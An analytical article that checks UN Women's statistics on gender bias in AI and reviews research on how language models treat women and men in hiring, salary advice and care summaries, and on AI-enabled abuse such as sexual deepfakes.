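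### The 20 per cent of sexist completions

In its second claim, UN Women said that about 20 per cent of sentence completions by "LLMs" in general were sexist. In UNESCO's study, that figure is for Llama 2 alone, which was a base model.

The test is therefore a good guide to what Llama 2 had learned from its training text, but not to what a person would get from a chatbot trained to avoid sexist answers. ChatGPT, which had that training, gave positive or neutral completions in over 80 per cent of cases.

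The two results measure different things, so they don't show that about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers were sexist too. An answer can be negative about a woman without being sexist, for example if it describes her as tired or unlucky, and a positive answer can be sexist if it praises her for obeying her husband. ChatGPT's result therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for its rate of sexist answers, and one can't calculate how much better it was than Llama 2.

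The result for Llama 2 still matters to some users. Meta let other companies download the model and build products on it, and a company that skipped the later training, or did it badly, could have released something close to what UNESCO tested. But both models were old by the time UN Women published its call. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and their developers had replaced both several times by June 2026. To be accurate, UN Women's sentence needed to name the model and the year.

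Readers would also have had trouble finding the source of the 20 per cent claim. In the version IPS distributed, UN Women attached the same web link to this claim and the one about British advertising agencies, although the first came from a UN agency and the second from an advertising trade body.

### How many agencies use AI, and how many people check it?

The Alliance attributed the 88 per cent to the annual census of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), which represents British agencies. In its announcement of the results, IPA (2026) reported that 88.3 per cent of agencies said AI was "having a considerable impact on how they work". Neither the announcement nor the IPA web page that the Alliance cited gives a figure for the use of generative AI. Unless the full census has a separate, almost identical figure for that, the Alliance presented a figure about the impact of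 AI as one about the use of generative AI.

Feeling the impact of AI is different from using it. An agency may feel the impact because its clients have started making their own advertisements, and it may use AI every day without much changing. In a survey by ISBA (2026), which represents British advertisers, 99 per cent of advertisers were engaging with generative AI and 65 per cent used it regularly, but only 28 per cent reported a meaningful impact on their day-to-day work. The survey also suggests that UN Women was right in substance, since generative AI is clearly routine in British marketing.

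The census has a second 88 per cent figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. According to Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount declines, finds IPA census*, the IPA sent an online questionnaire to 201 member agencies between September and November 2025, and the agencies that completed it employed 88 per cent of the estimated workforce of all members. That high response makes the census a good guide to IPA members, but it doesn't cover agencies outside the institute.

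UN Women also cited the claim that only 51 per cent of marketers use human oversight to test AI-made advertising before release. The Alliance credited this figure to a 2025 publication by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body, on the industry's readiness for responsible AI. UN Women's argument therefore combines data on British agencies with data from an American organisation's survey. Neither UN Women nor the Alliance gave the question's wording or the number of respondents.

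The wording could make a large difference. In the same year, IAB's *State of Data 2025* (2025) surveyed more than 500 experts at agencies, brands and publishers about AI in media campaigns. MediaPost's *IAB Benchmarks AI Adoption, Evolving Impact On Advertising* reported that 33 per cent of them cited mandatory human oversight of AI outputs. The two results do not contradict each other, because many companies may have people check AI-made material without requiring it.

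Even taken at face value, the 51 per cent figure would mean that slightly more than half of marketers use human checks, which does not support UN Women's conclusion that decisions about who appears in advertising are made "largely without human scrutiny". The figure also does not show what the checks are for. A reviewer may be looking for copyright problems, false claims about the product or image errors such as extra fingers, and approve a stereotype without noticing.

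### Did the advertising study prove that inclusion pays?

UN Women wrote that the Unstereotype Alliance had "proved" that inclusive advertising raises profit, sales and brand value. *Inclusion = Income* (Thomaz, Stephen and colleagues, 2024) studied 392 brands in 58 countries from 2020 to 2023. The brands belonged to Bayer Consumer Health, Diageo, Mars, Mondelēz and Unilever. Felipe Thomaz and Andrew Stephen, of Oxford University's Saïd Business School, did the analysis and wrote the report with UN Women staff.

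For most brands, the researchers measured inclusiveness with a single question from a commercial advertising test. Viewers rated, on a five-point scale, whether an advertisement gave a positive image of its female characters that "sets a good example for others", and answered the same question about male characters. More than 880,000 viewers rated 5,956 campaigns, and the average was 4.41 for female characters and 4.27 for male ones. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for each brand in each country and year. They classed scores of 4.0 or more as high, which covered 65 per cent of the observations. For the Mars brands, they instead used a measure from the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in the media.

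They then compared the two groups, using a statistical model that related each year's results to the previous year's advertising. In simplified form:

sales this year = brand's usual level + country's usual level + effect of last year's score + everything else

The design has strengths. It uses sales records as well as opinions, covers many markets, and allows for each brand's usual level, so it does not simply compare famous brands with obscure ones. The time lag also makes it less likely that this year's sales explain last year's advertising. Campaigns with higher scores had 3.46 per cent higher short-term sales, and high-scoring brands had 16.26 per cent higher sales one to two years later. Thomaz and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect between countries or product types.

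Other changes could explain the growth in sales, because companies chose their own advertising rather than being randomly assigned inclusive or stereotyped advertisements. They may have changed other things at the same time. Suppose a company decides in 2021 that one of its brands is promising, so it hires a better agency, improves the product and spends more on promotion. The new advertisements are more likeable, so viewers give the characters higher marks, and sales rise in 2022. The model could attribute growth that came from the investment to the inclusive portrayal. A time lag does not solve this, because a brand that is improving one year often keeps improving the next.

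The viewers' question adds to the uncertainty because it measures whether people approve of a character, which is related to the absence of stereotypes but not the same. Viewers who admire a mother who does all the housework might say she sets a good example. Thomaz and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that advertisements with the highest scores, particularly for female characters, often also featured a wider range of skin colours, ages and body sizes. That makes the score a reasonable indirect measure, but it doesn't rule out that people gave high marks to well-made advertisements in general, and that those sold more.

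Mars supplied the evidence closest to an experiment. For each of 218 advertisements, it compared purchases by households that had seen the advertisement with purchases by households that had not. Women made up 39 per cent of the characters in the advertisements with poor or average sales results, 48 per cent in the good ones and 58 per cent in the excellent ones. The household comparison helps to show which advertisements worked, but not why, because those with more women may have differed in other ways. A proper test would show stereotyped and unstereotyped versions of the same advertisement to separate, randomly chosen groups of households and compare what each group bought.

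Without such a test, "proved" is too strong, and "associated with" would be accurate. Thomaz and colleagues used the weaker phrase in one passage, but elsewhere they wrote that the study "irrefutably demonstrates" the commercial benefit. They did not publish margins of error for the main results, so readers can't tell how precise the 16.26 per cent figure is. In *Inclusion = Income* (2024), a preliminary version from June of that year, the Unstereotype Alliance wrote that it had "aimed to prove" that progressive advertising was good for business. UN Women used "proves" in the headline of its announcement that September, *New research proves that inclusive advertising boosts sales and brand value* (2024).

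UN Women's claim about profit has even less support, because the study did not measure profit. Thomaz and colleagues inferred higher margins from "pricing power", assuming that costs stayed the same. Pricing power is a survey measure of whether consumers think a brand is worth more than it costs, so a 54 per cent increase does not mean that companies could charge 54 per cent more. The 62 per cent first-choice figure is also relative. If 10 per cent of consumers put a low-scoring brand first, 16.2 per cent would put a high-scoring one first.

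None of this research concerned AI. UN Women placed it under the heading "Inclusive AI is a commercial imperative", but it supports that claim only if AI tools make advertising more or less inclusive than people would without them. Thomaz and colleagues did not compare advertising made with and without AI.

### Does the case survive without these figures?

UN Women can reply that the problem may be real even if the statistic is poor. Researchers have measured gender bias directly in particular systems. Buolamwini and Gebru's facial analysis tests and the tests showing that liver disease models missed more women than men are much better evidence than the Berkeley list. Both used known numbers of women and men and reported the errors for each group separately.

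Other organisations have reached similar conclusions to UN Women's. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), an American report from October, identified four recurring mechanisms. Three are familiar from the research on sources of bias: an unequal past, existing stereotypes and feedback into later training data. The fourth is that AI makes bias harder to detect because its output seems objective. In Australia, the Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), led by Elise Stephenson, set out to map the gendered harms of AI. Both organisations campaign for women's equality, so their agreement with UN Women is weaker evidence than a controlled test would be. However, computer scientists have independently documented the mechanisms they describe.

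UN Women could have made almost the same argument accurately. It could have said that by 2021, researchers and journalists had documented gender bias in at least 59 AI systems, that about a fifth of one base model's completions in a 2024 UNESCO study were sexist, and that brands whose characters viewers rated more highly tended to sell more. These claims are less striking than the published ones, but a hostile reader could not dismiss them by checking the footnotes.

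The demand also doesn't depend on how common bias is. Governments require crash tests for every new car model without first finding out what percentage of models are dangerous. If nobody knows how many AI systems treat women worse, that is a reason to make developers test their systems and publish the results, which would show how many do.

The weak figures do make it harder for governments to decide what to do first. A ministry with a limited budget needs to know whether bias is worse in hiring, medicine or lending, and how large the harm is in each, but a count of published examples mostly shows where researchers and journalists have looked. The count is also useless for measuring progress. The list goes back to 1988 and keeps systems that companies have long since repaired or withdrawn, so the figure would still be 44 per cent even if every developer removed gender bias from its products.

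## Do today's AI models treat women and men differently?

Most of the models that researchers have tested treat women and men differently, usually by a small amount, and the direction depends on the task. Recent models asked to choose between equally qualified job applicants tend to favour women slightly. In tests of salary advice, several models suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and one model played down women's illnesses when summarising their care records.

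The evidence comes mainly from paired tests. A researcher gives a model two inputs that are identical except for gender, often two copies of a CV with different first names, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ consistently over thousands of pairs, the cause must be gender or something else that the names suggest. Economists have long tested human employers the same way, by sending made-up applications to real job advertisements.

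### Recent models and job applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models the role of a human resources manager. They invented pairs of candidates for about 6,000 entry-level vacancies at large American companies. The man and the woman in each pair had the same education, work history and age, and names that suggested the same race. The model saw one candidate at a time and could only answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs.

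In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer. The gap therefore depends on the pairs that split:

gap = (pairs where only the man advanced − pairs where only the woman advanced) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, this is (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. No other model significantly favoured men. The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo and seven of the newer models.

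| Model and developer | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 1,200 | 1,502 | 0.63 for women |
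| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 819 | 1,016 | 0.41 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 499 | 586 | 0.18 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 1,738 | 1,684 | 0.11 for men (not significant) |

Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women, although Gemma's gap was too small to pass a stricter threshold that accounts for testing many models at once. Most of the gaps are small. If GLM-5.1 screened 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical CVs, about seven more women than men would get an interview. With Claude 3 Haiku, 58 more women would get one, a large gap for a model that advanced only about a quarter of all candidates.

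GPT-5.4-mini gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,422 pairs, or 7 per cent. About half of these favoured the man and half the woman, so the average gap was small, but changing an applicant's name could still change the result.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the bias had reversed between generations of models, probably because developers had changed how they train models after the base stage. But they tested only one model from 2023, which is too few to establish how that generation behaved, and that model was unusually lenient, advancing 91 per cent of candidates.

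*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested that explanation more directly by comparing ten recent models with their base models. Each version made 121,600 choices about which of two applicants to interview, for jobs in 76 mostly graduate occupations. The models tended to prefer women. Later training moved them a further 1.1 percentage points towards women on average, but much of that came from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without that model, the average shift was 0.5 points. Later training explains some of the preference for women, but apparently not much of it in most of these models.

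Age mattered more than gender. After further training, the models were between 1.2 and 12.7 points less likely to choose applicants over 45 than applicants under 35 with the same record. Bone and colleagues also measured the share of applications that at least nine of the ten models would usually reject. It rose from 5.6 per cent with the base models to 17.3 per cent with the further-trained ones, mainly because the further-trained models agreed more about who was best qualified. With those models, the share was 20.1 per cent for the older applicants and 14.5 per cent for the younger ones. Applicants rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer's software has the same preferences.

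### Why hiring tests disagree

The best-known older study, by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in 2024, found a strong preference for men. The researchers tested three models with CVs that differed only in the name. The test allowed more than three million comparisons between CVs and jobs, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. The models favoured names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time and women's names 11 per cent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). The models never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

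Like the Ada-002 model that UNESCO tested, those models produced embeddings, which were used to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The result is a reason for concern about one kind of search software, but it does not contradict tests of chatbots.

Studies of chatbots also disagree, particularly about race and gender together. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women received higher scores than equally qualified men, but Black men received lower ones. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The researchers estimated in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that such biases could affect the job opportunities of hundreds of thousands of workers. By contrast, studies by Gao and colleagues and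 by Bone and colleagues found that most newer models slightly favoured Black applicants. But an average for all Black applicants can hide worse treatment of Black men, just as average error rates hid facial analysis software's failures with darker-skinned women.

The order of the candidates can affect a model's hiring choice more than their gender does. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose the better of two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped, for a total of 30,800 requests. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of cases, and every model significantly favoured women. But they chose the first candidate in 63.5 per cent of cases.

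Because the test gave each gender the first place equally often, the two percentages can be separated. Let *w* be the share of cases in which a woman listed first won, and *m* the same for a man:

(*w* + *m*) ÷ 2 = 63.5%

(*w* + 100% − *m*) ÷ 2 = 56.9%

This gives a woman listed first about a 70 per cent chance of being chosen over the man below her, and a man listed first about a 57 per cent chance of being chosen over the woman below him. An employer whose software always listed men first would therefore get more men than women, even though the models favour women. A researcher who always used that order could wrongly report a bias in favour of men.

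The job and the wording of the CV also affected the result. Rozado found that models chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a moderate correlation of 0.48, and that the preference for women was not significant for carpenters. The models seemed to combine a general preference for women with stereotypes about who does which job. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen to 58.9 per cent. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label to men and women equally often, the preference disappeared.

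The same model can give opposite results in different tests. *FAIRE* (2025) had models rank CVs, with 1 as the best rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, although it favoured women in Rozado's test. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards women in both. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggested that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

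Whether a model favors women or men can depend on what it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same CV, a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found only a bias against men.

### Advice about pay

People also ask chatbots what salary to request. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, 2025) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four ChatGPT versions, asking what opening salary to propose for a new technology worker. They varied the worker's pronouns, university and degree subject, and wrote the prompts from either the worker's or the employer's point of view.

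When the worker asked, all four versions suggested higher salaries for "he" than for "she", by an average of $783 to $1,324, or about 1 per cent of the salary. When the employer asked, none of the differences between "he" and "she" met the researchers' strict threshold for significance, and the two largest, for GPT-4o and one GPT-3.5 version, favoured women.

Other details changed the figure much more. A literature degree lowered the suggestion by an average of $12,186 compared with giving no subject, and a Harvard degree raised it by $7,100 compared with naming no university. GPT-4o suggested an average of $22,357 more to workers than to employers. Three of the four versions suggested more for a graduate of Hogwarts, the fictional school of magic, than for someone who named no university. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the models were too inconsistent to trust for this task, which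 is a problem for men as well as women.

A 1 per cent difference can still add up. If a woman follows the advice and starts on $1,000 less than a man, and both salaries rise by 3 per cent a year, she will have earned about $75,000 less after 40 years. The actual loss depends on how far people follow the advice and whether the employer would have paid more, neither of which the experiment tested. The experiment also used salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology pay is unusually high. For that reason, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used Denver for its own salary test.

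More recent models also give women and men different advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), a study from October, tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, 6,000 queries stated the person's gender. In another, with 20,000 queries for each model, only names signalled it. The size of the salary gap depended on the model and the situation, but all four models recommended a wider negotiating range (the distance between the lowest and highest figures) for men, by an average of $2,961. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range was $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's was $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women.

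A wider range may have a higher top figure, which encourages a person to ask for more, or a lower bottom figure, which encourages them to accept less, so it isn't necessarily better. The researchers interpreted the wider range as greater flexibility in the outcomes men were encouraged to pursue. The consistent direction is notable because GPT-5.4-mini showed no gender gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring test.

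Some advice may also disadvantage men. Earlier research that Rozado reviewed found that models judging relationship conflicts favoured people with women's or gender-neutral names over those with men's names.

### Summaries of care records

Social care and health workers in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise long case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested such summaries for gender bias, using real records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record and had four models summarise both at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, from 2019, served as a comparison.

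The test used a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a system meets if its output about a person would stay the same if only that person's gender were different. Two summaries can differ in wording without differing in substance, so Rickman compared their tone, the topics they covered and how often they used particular words. Rickman first checked the tools for measuring tone, and stopped using one that gave different scores to records that were identical except for gender.

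Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in topics or word use. Gemma used terms for physical health 15,065 times in summaries about men and 14,391 times in those about women, a difference of about 5 per cent. For mental health terms, the difference was about 8 per cent. Gemma used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It wrote that one man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". It described another man as having a "complex medical history" but left out "complex" for the woman with the same conditions.

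Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, which could work against them because councils allocate care according to need. A social worker who reads that a woman manages well "despite" her limitations may decide that she can wait. The main problem was that Gemma left things out of women's summaries. It rarely made things up. Across all four models and more than 1.5 million checks, Rickman found only 18 medical terms in summaries that weren't in the original records.

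*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary from September 2026, argued that the bias came from one model's training and was not inherent to the technology, since Llama 3 did not have this gap. That reading is reasonable, and it means a council can reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully. The commentary also claimed that Gemma had turned women's physical problems into emotional ones, but this goes further than the results, in which Gemma mentioned mental health more often for men.

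Three limits affect how much a council should rely on the study today. Both newer models were small versions from 2024. Llama 3 also prepared the male and female records, so it would be useful to check its good result on records prepared another way. Rickman did not measure whether social workers who read the summaries would make different decisions.

### How models portray women and men

A model can also treat women and men differently when it invents people. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan compared the ages of women and men in 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models, according to Walsh's account for the University of California. Their study, published in *Nature* in October 2025, found that women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupations and social roles, with the greatest difference in high-status, well-paid jobs. American census data show no such systematic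 age difference in the workforce.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using clearly female or male names. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated more recently and had less work experience. When the model evaluated CVs, it rated older men more highly than women for the same jobs.

Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and found that it favoured women by 1.85 points. Both results can be correct, because Gao and colleagues gave the man and the woman the same age and work history, which left the model no chance to assume that the woman was less experienced. A paired test can therefore miss a stereotype by supplying facts that the model would otherwise fill in. This matters when someone asks a chatbot to draft a CV from a few details or to describe a typical candidate.

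Portrayal can be biased in several ways at once. Gadhia found more women in OLMo 3's stories, but that is not necessarily fairer if the women are usually junior to the men.

AI-generated medical records have a similar problem. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* had seven openly available models generate patient records for 20 diseases. For 14 of the diseases, all seven models produced a mix of women and men that differed significantly from the real one. Only pre-eclampsia, which occurs in pregnancy, and prostate cancer showed no significant difference in any model. Diagnostic software trained on such records could misestimate how likely women and men are to have a disease. The models included Llama 2 and others of similar age, so newer ones may perform differently.

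The evidence on images is older. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* examined Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, by checking its training pictures, the pictures it generated, and CLIP, a component that connects words with images. CLIP associated men more closely with careers, science and engineering, and women with family, the arts and caregiving. Skin colour made the biases stronger. These results help explain the stereotyped pictures people noticed in early image generators, but they don't show how often generators from 2026 produce them.

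### Why a model can pass a direct question

A chatbot asked whether women are as good at managing people as men will usually say yes, because developers reward such answers in later training. That training may have little effect when the chatbot is asked to compare two CVs, because the request doesn't mention stereotypes. This kind of training left the implicit bias of the Llama 3.2 models about the same.

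Rozado's experiment shows that a preference can be clear in one test and barely detectable in another. When the models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored very slightly higher. The difference was 9 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary, and was not significant for any individual model. When the models had to choose between the same CVs side by side, all 22 significantly favoured women.

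A forced choice magnifies small differences. For example, a model's calculations might slightly favour the woman, at 8.02 to 7.98 (invented numbers). If the model has to score each candidate in whole numbers, both get an 8 and the test finds no bias. If it has to choose one, it picks the woman, and it may do so every time the candidates are this close. Employers often make this kind of choice at the end of recruitment, when the remaining candidates are all good.

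Ordinary users are unlikely to notice the difference. A woman who asks for salary advice sees only her own answer, which may look sensible, and can't tell what advice a man would have received. To find the difference, someone has to ask the same question many times as a woman and as a man, then compare the answers.

### What developers publish

Developers are in the best position to run such tests before release, but they publish few results on fairness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all developers of leading models report capability scores, but reporting on responsible AI tests, including those for fairness, remains sparse. There are no standardised data for tracking fairness over time. Major developers' average score on a transparency index also fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

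Academics, not the models' developers, ran all the gender tests described above, and they often chose small, cheap models or ones they could download. Gao and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's newer models, although reasoning models were no less biased than the others in Rozado's test. Small models are a sensible choice for research on hiring, because an employer with thousands of applications may use one to save money. But the newest of these studies appeared in October 2026, before the most capable models now on sale, so the results may not apply to those models.

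### From paired tests to real decisions

A paired test is good evidence of cause. If only the name changes and the answers change consistently, better qualifications can't be the explanation. The test can also detect bias towards either women or men, which is how researchers discovered that many models favour women.

The design works less well where women's and men's records differ. Rickman had to remove cases that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. A poor summary may do women the most harm in cases like these. In real CVs, the way people write can also be a proxy for gender, according to research cited in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*. A test that changes only the names would miss the effect of these differences in writing.

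A model that gives women and men with identical data the same answer can still be less accurate for one group. The models that missed liver disease in more women than men might have given the same answer to two identical sets of blood results. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes models that searched social media posts for signs of anorexia and missed it many times more often in women than in men. Researchers can find such errors only by comparing predictions with the conditions people actually had.

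Paired tests of models also leave out human decisions. Applicants choose whether to apply, recruiters may ignore a model's score, and the manager who would otherwise decide may be more biased than the model. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) studied these effects in two field experiments between November 2021 and February 2022.

In the first, they advertised a real job for a web developer. They told a random group of applicants that AI software would assess them and told the others that a hiring team would. The rest of the process was the same. The mention of AI reduced the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36 per cent, because more women and fewer men finished their applications. The quality and number of completed applications did not fall. Surveys suggested that some women expected less bias from software than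 from people.

In the second experiment, employers in the technology sector evaluated the applications. When they could see the names, they gave women substantially lower scores than men. When the researchers hid the names, women and men scored equally, so the evaluators' bias was the likely cause of the gap. Showing the names together with the AI software's scores also removed the gap. With both effects combined, AI raised the share of women among the top 10 per cent of applicants by 160 per cent.

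This is stronger evidence about real recruitment than any paired test of a chatbot, because it includes the behaviour of applicants and evaluators. However, it covers one kind of job in a male-dominated industry, and the screening software predates ChatGPT. The researchers also measured evaluations but not who got a job or how well they did it.

Avery and colleagues calculated that their software would have had to be substantially biased against women to place fewer of them among the top applicants than recruitment without AI did. That result depends on how biased the human evaluators were. A model that slightly favours women might offset prejudice in one company but disadvantage men in another where recruiters already treated everyone equally. An employer would have to compare its own decisions with and without the software to find out which is happening.

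## How has AI changed abuse of women and girls?

The models in the hiring and salary tests treated women and men differently without being instructed to. In online abuse, a person chooses the victim, and AI makes the abuse cheaper and quicker. Generative AI has clearly made fake sexual images easier to produce, but the number of women it has harmed is much less certain, and some of the laws against this abuse are too new to have shown results.

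### What has become cheaper

In 2019, making a sexual deepfake took skill or money. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, found that many face-swapping programs required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. One website that made videos to order needed 250 photographs of the person and took two days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, users of the social network X could get a chatbot to digitally undress a real person with one picture and a few words.

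Someone who needs 250 photographs of a woman will probably choose a celebrity, but can target a classmate, a colleague or a former partner if one photograph is enough.

The design of the software can also determine who the victims are. DeepNude, which appeared in June 2019, was a nudification app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Its developers had trained it on pictures of women, and it did not work on men. Unbalanced training data usually make a product work less well for women, but in this case they made women the only people the product could harm.

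*How AI is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), a UN Women paper written with the campaigner Laura Bates, describes how AI makes abuse easier in ways other than generating images. Bots can spread false rumours about a woman faster than human trolls could. Abusers can impersonate her or blackmail her with a fabricated picture. Software that gathers scattered information from the internet is a particular danger to women hiding from violent partners, because details that reveal little separately may together show where they live.

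All of this is plausible, but Cerise and colleagues had little data on how often it happens. They reported that between half and two-thirds of women had experienced or witnessed each of these kinds of abuse. Those figures come from a 2021 study of 51 countries, done before ChatGPT was released.

### What UN Women's survey measured

The figures on violence in UN Women's June text come from a single survey, led by Julie Posetti of City St George's, University of London. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported the result on AI in December 2025. A second brief with the same title (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) added the results on images in April.

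The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in five languages. UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners distributed it through their networks, and participants helped to recruit others, a method called "snowballing". The researchers received 1,588 valid responses and analysed those from the 874 people who had answered all the key questions, of whom 641 were women, from 119 countries.

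The researchers asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any online abuse a person had experienced had involved AI technologies. Of the 558 women who answered, 23.8 per cent, or about 133, said yes. If none of the 83 women who skipped the question had experienced such abuse, the share would be 21 per cent. The answers depend heavily on the respondent's judgement, because a woman may not know whether a bot or a person wrote the messages she received.

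The women surveyed selected the kinds of image abuse they had personally experienced. Twelve per cent said someone had shared their personal images without consent, which may include images that were not sexual. Six per cent reported deepfakes or manipulated images, which may include pictures edited without AI. The rates differed by profession, and women could select more than one profession.

| Kind of abuse | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
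|---|---|---|---|
| Online abuse involving AI | 19% | 28% | 30% |
| Personal images shared without consent | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Four times as many women reported abuse involving AI as reported deepfakes. Even if all the manipulated images were made with AI, about two-thirds or more of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse must have experienced some other form of it. Other uses of AI were apparently more common among these women than deepfakes, which get most of the attention from the press and legislators. Posetti and colleagues plan to describe these other uses in a later report.

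The results apply to women who speak publicly for work or a cause and who belong to the networks that distributed the survey. A campaigner who has received threats is more likely than a nurse or an accountant to be on the mailing list of a group that works on journalists' safety. She may also be more willing to answer 50 questions about abuse. Posetti and colleagues wrote that the results cannot be generalised, though they thought many of the patterns might apply more widely. UN Women described the respondents correctly in June, but headlines about "one in four women" would be wrong.

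The survey also can't show that AI-assisted abuse affects women more than men. It had 210 male respondents, but the two briefs give results only for women.

It also does not show that more women are now abused online. Posetti's team ran a similar survey of women journalists in 2020, before generative AI became widespread. That year 73 per cent had experienced online violence in their work, compared with 75 per cent in 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share who connected offline attacks or harassment with online violence rose from 20 to 42 per cent. The two surveys reached different groups of journalists, and the researchers did not ask whether AI had contributed to the offline attacks. The comparison suggests that abuse of women journalists was already very common in 2020 and has become more serious since, for reasons that may or may not include AI.

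### Are nearly all deepfakes sexual images of women?

The best-known statistic on this subject circulates in several versions, none of which appears in UN Women's June text. Cerise and colleagues wrote that 98 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99 per cent of the pornographic ones featured women. Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* repeated those numbers in July 2026. At the opening of the Geneva dialogue that month, UN General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock gave the figures as 99 per cent sexual and 96 per cent of those aimed at women and girls, according to Wang and Chen (2026) in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

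FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, from a Northern Irish fact-checking organisation, traced similar claims by three local politicians to two company reports. The older one is by Ajder and colleagues, whose employer, Deeptrace, sold technology for detecting deepfakes. In June and July 2019 they counted 14,678 deepfake videos, of which 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on general pornography sites:

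(13,254 + 802) ÷ 14,678 = 96%

That leaves only 622 videos of any other kind, partly because of where the researchers looked. They counted the videos on sites devoted to deepfake pornography. On YouTube, they counted only videos from channels that mainly published deepfakes, because a keyword search returned too many videos about deepfakes. They would have missed a fake film scene or political joke on an ordinary user's channel. If they missed 5,000 such videos, the sexual share would have been 71 per cent.

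Ajder and colleagues also reported that everyone in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman. They took names from video titles on the five largest deepfake pornography sites and looked up each person's gender in Wikidata, a public database. This method works for actresses and singers but not for a private person who is not in the database. In deepfakes on YouTube, by contrast, 61 per cent of the people were men.

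The newer report, *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023), comes from Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about identity fraud. Its analysts studied 95,820 videos and arrived at the figures of 98 and 99 per cent (Euronews, 2023). They also announced a 550 per cent increase in deepfakes since 2019, but they calculated it by comparing their own total with Deeptrace's, so some of the increase may come from a wider search.

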